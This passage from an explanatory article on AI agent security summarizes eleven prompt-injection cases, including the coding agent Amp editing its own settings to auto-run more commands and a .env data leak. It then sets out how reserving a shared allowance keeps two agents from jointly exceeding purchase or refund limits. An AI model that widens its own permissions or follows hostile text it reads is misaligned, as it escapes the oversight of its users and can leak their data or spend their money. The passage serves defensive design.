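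Untrusted data influenced an action in all eleven cases almost by definition, because every attack relied on hostile text that the agent processed. Ten of the eleven come from one security researcher's blog, so the counts don't show how common each failure is across all products.

Sometimes there is a simpler fix than tracking data. The coding agent Amp, for example, could edit its own settings file and add to the list of commands that ran automatically. Making that file read-only to the agent would have stopped this without any labels. Labels matter more in a case like the `.env` file, where the agent has good reasons both to read the data and to use the network.

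### Reserving part of a shared allowance

Labels don't help with the two purchases, because no data went anywhere it shouldn't. A monitor can enforce the limit only if it covers both agents, since each agent's own record shows one permitted purchase.

A shared count isn't enough if the agents can check it at the same moment. The shop's refund rule has this weakness. If two agents each propose a £30 refund on a new order, both may find no earlier refunds in the payment records, and together they exceed the £50 limit. Zhou and Zhang's answer is to reserve part of the allowance before acting. For the single purchase, this would work as follows:

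1. Agent A asks to buy the item. The system checks that one purchase remains and reserves it, in a single step that nothing can interrupt.
2. Agent B asks to buy the item. No purchase remains, so the system refuses, even though A hasn't bought anything yet.
3. Agent A places the order. If the shop confirms it, the allowance is spent. If the shop confirms that the order failed, the system can release the reservation.
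4. If the shop doesn't answer, the order may or may not have gone through. The system keeps the reservation until it finds out.

Agent A may also retry after a timeout. If both attempts carry the same identifier, a shop that supports this can recognise the repeat and avoid selling a second item. Databases and payment systems have long used such methods, which assume that a retry repeats the original request. If the agent instead switches to another shop or splits the order, the new request has a different identifier. Keeping the reservation covers this case too, provided every purchase must draw on the same allowance.

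If the user withdraws permission while the outcome is unknown, the system can block further attempts, but cancelling the original order requires the shop's cooperation.
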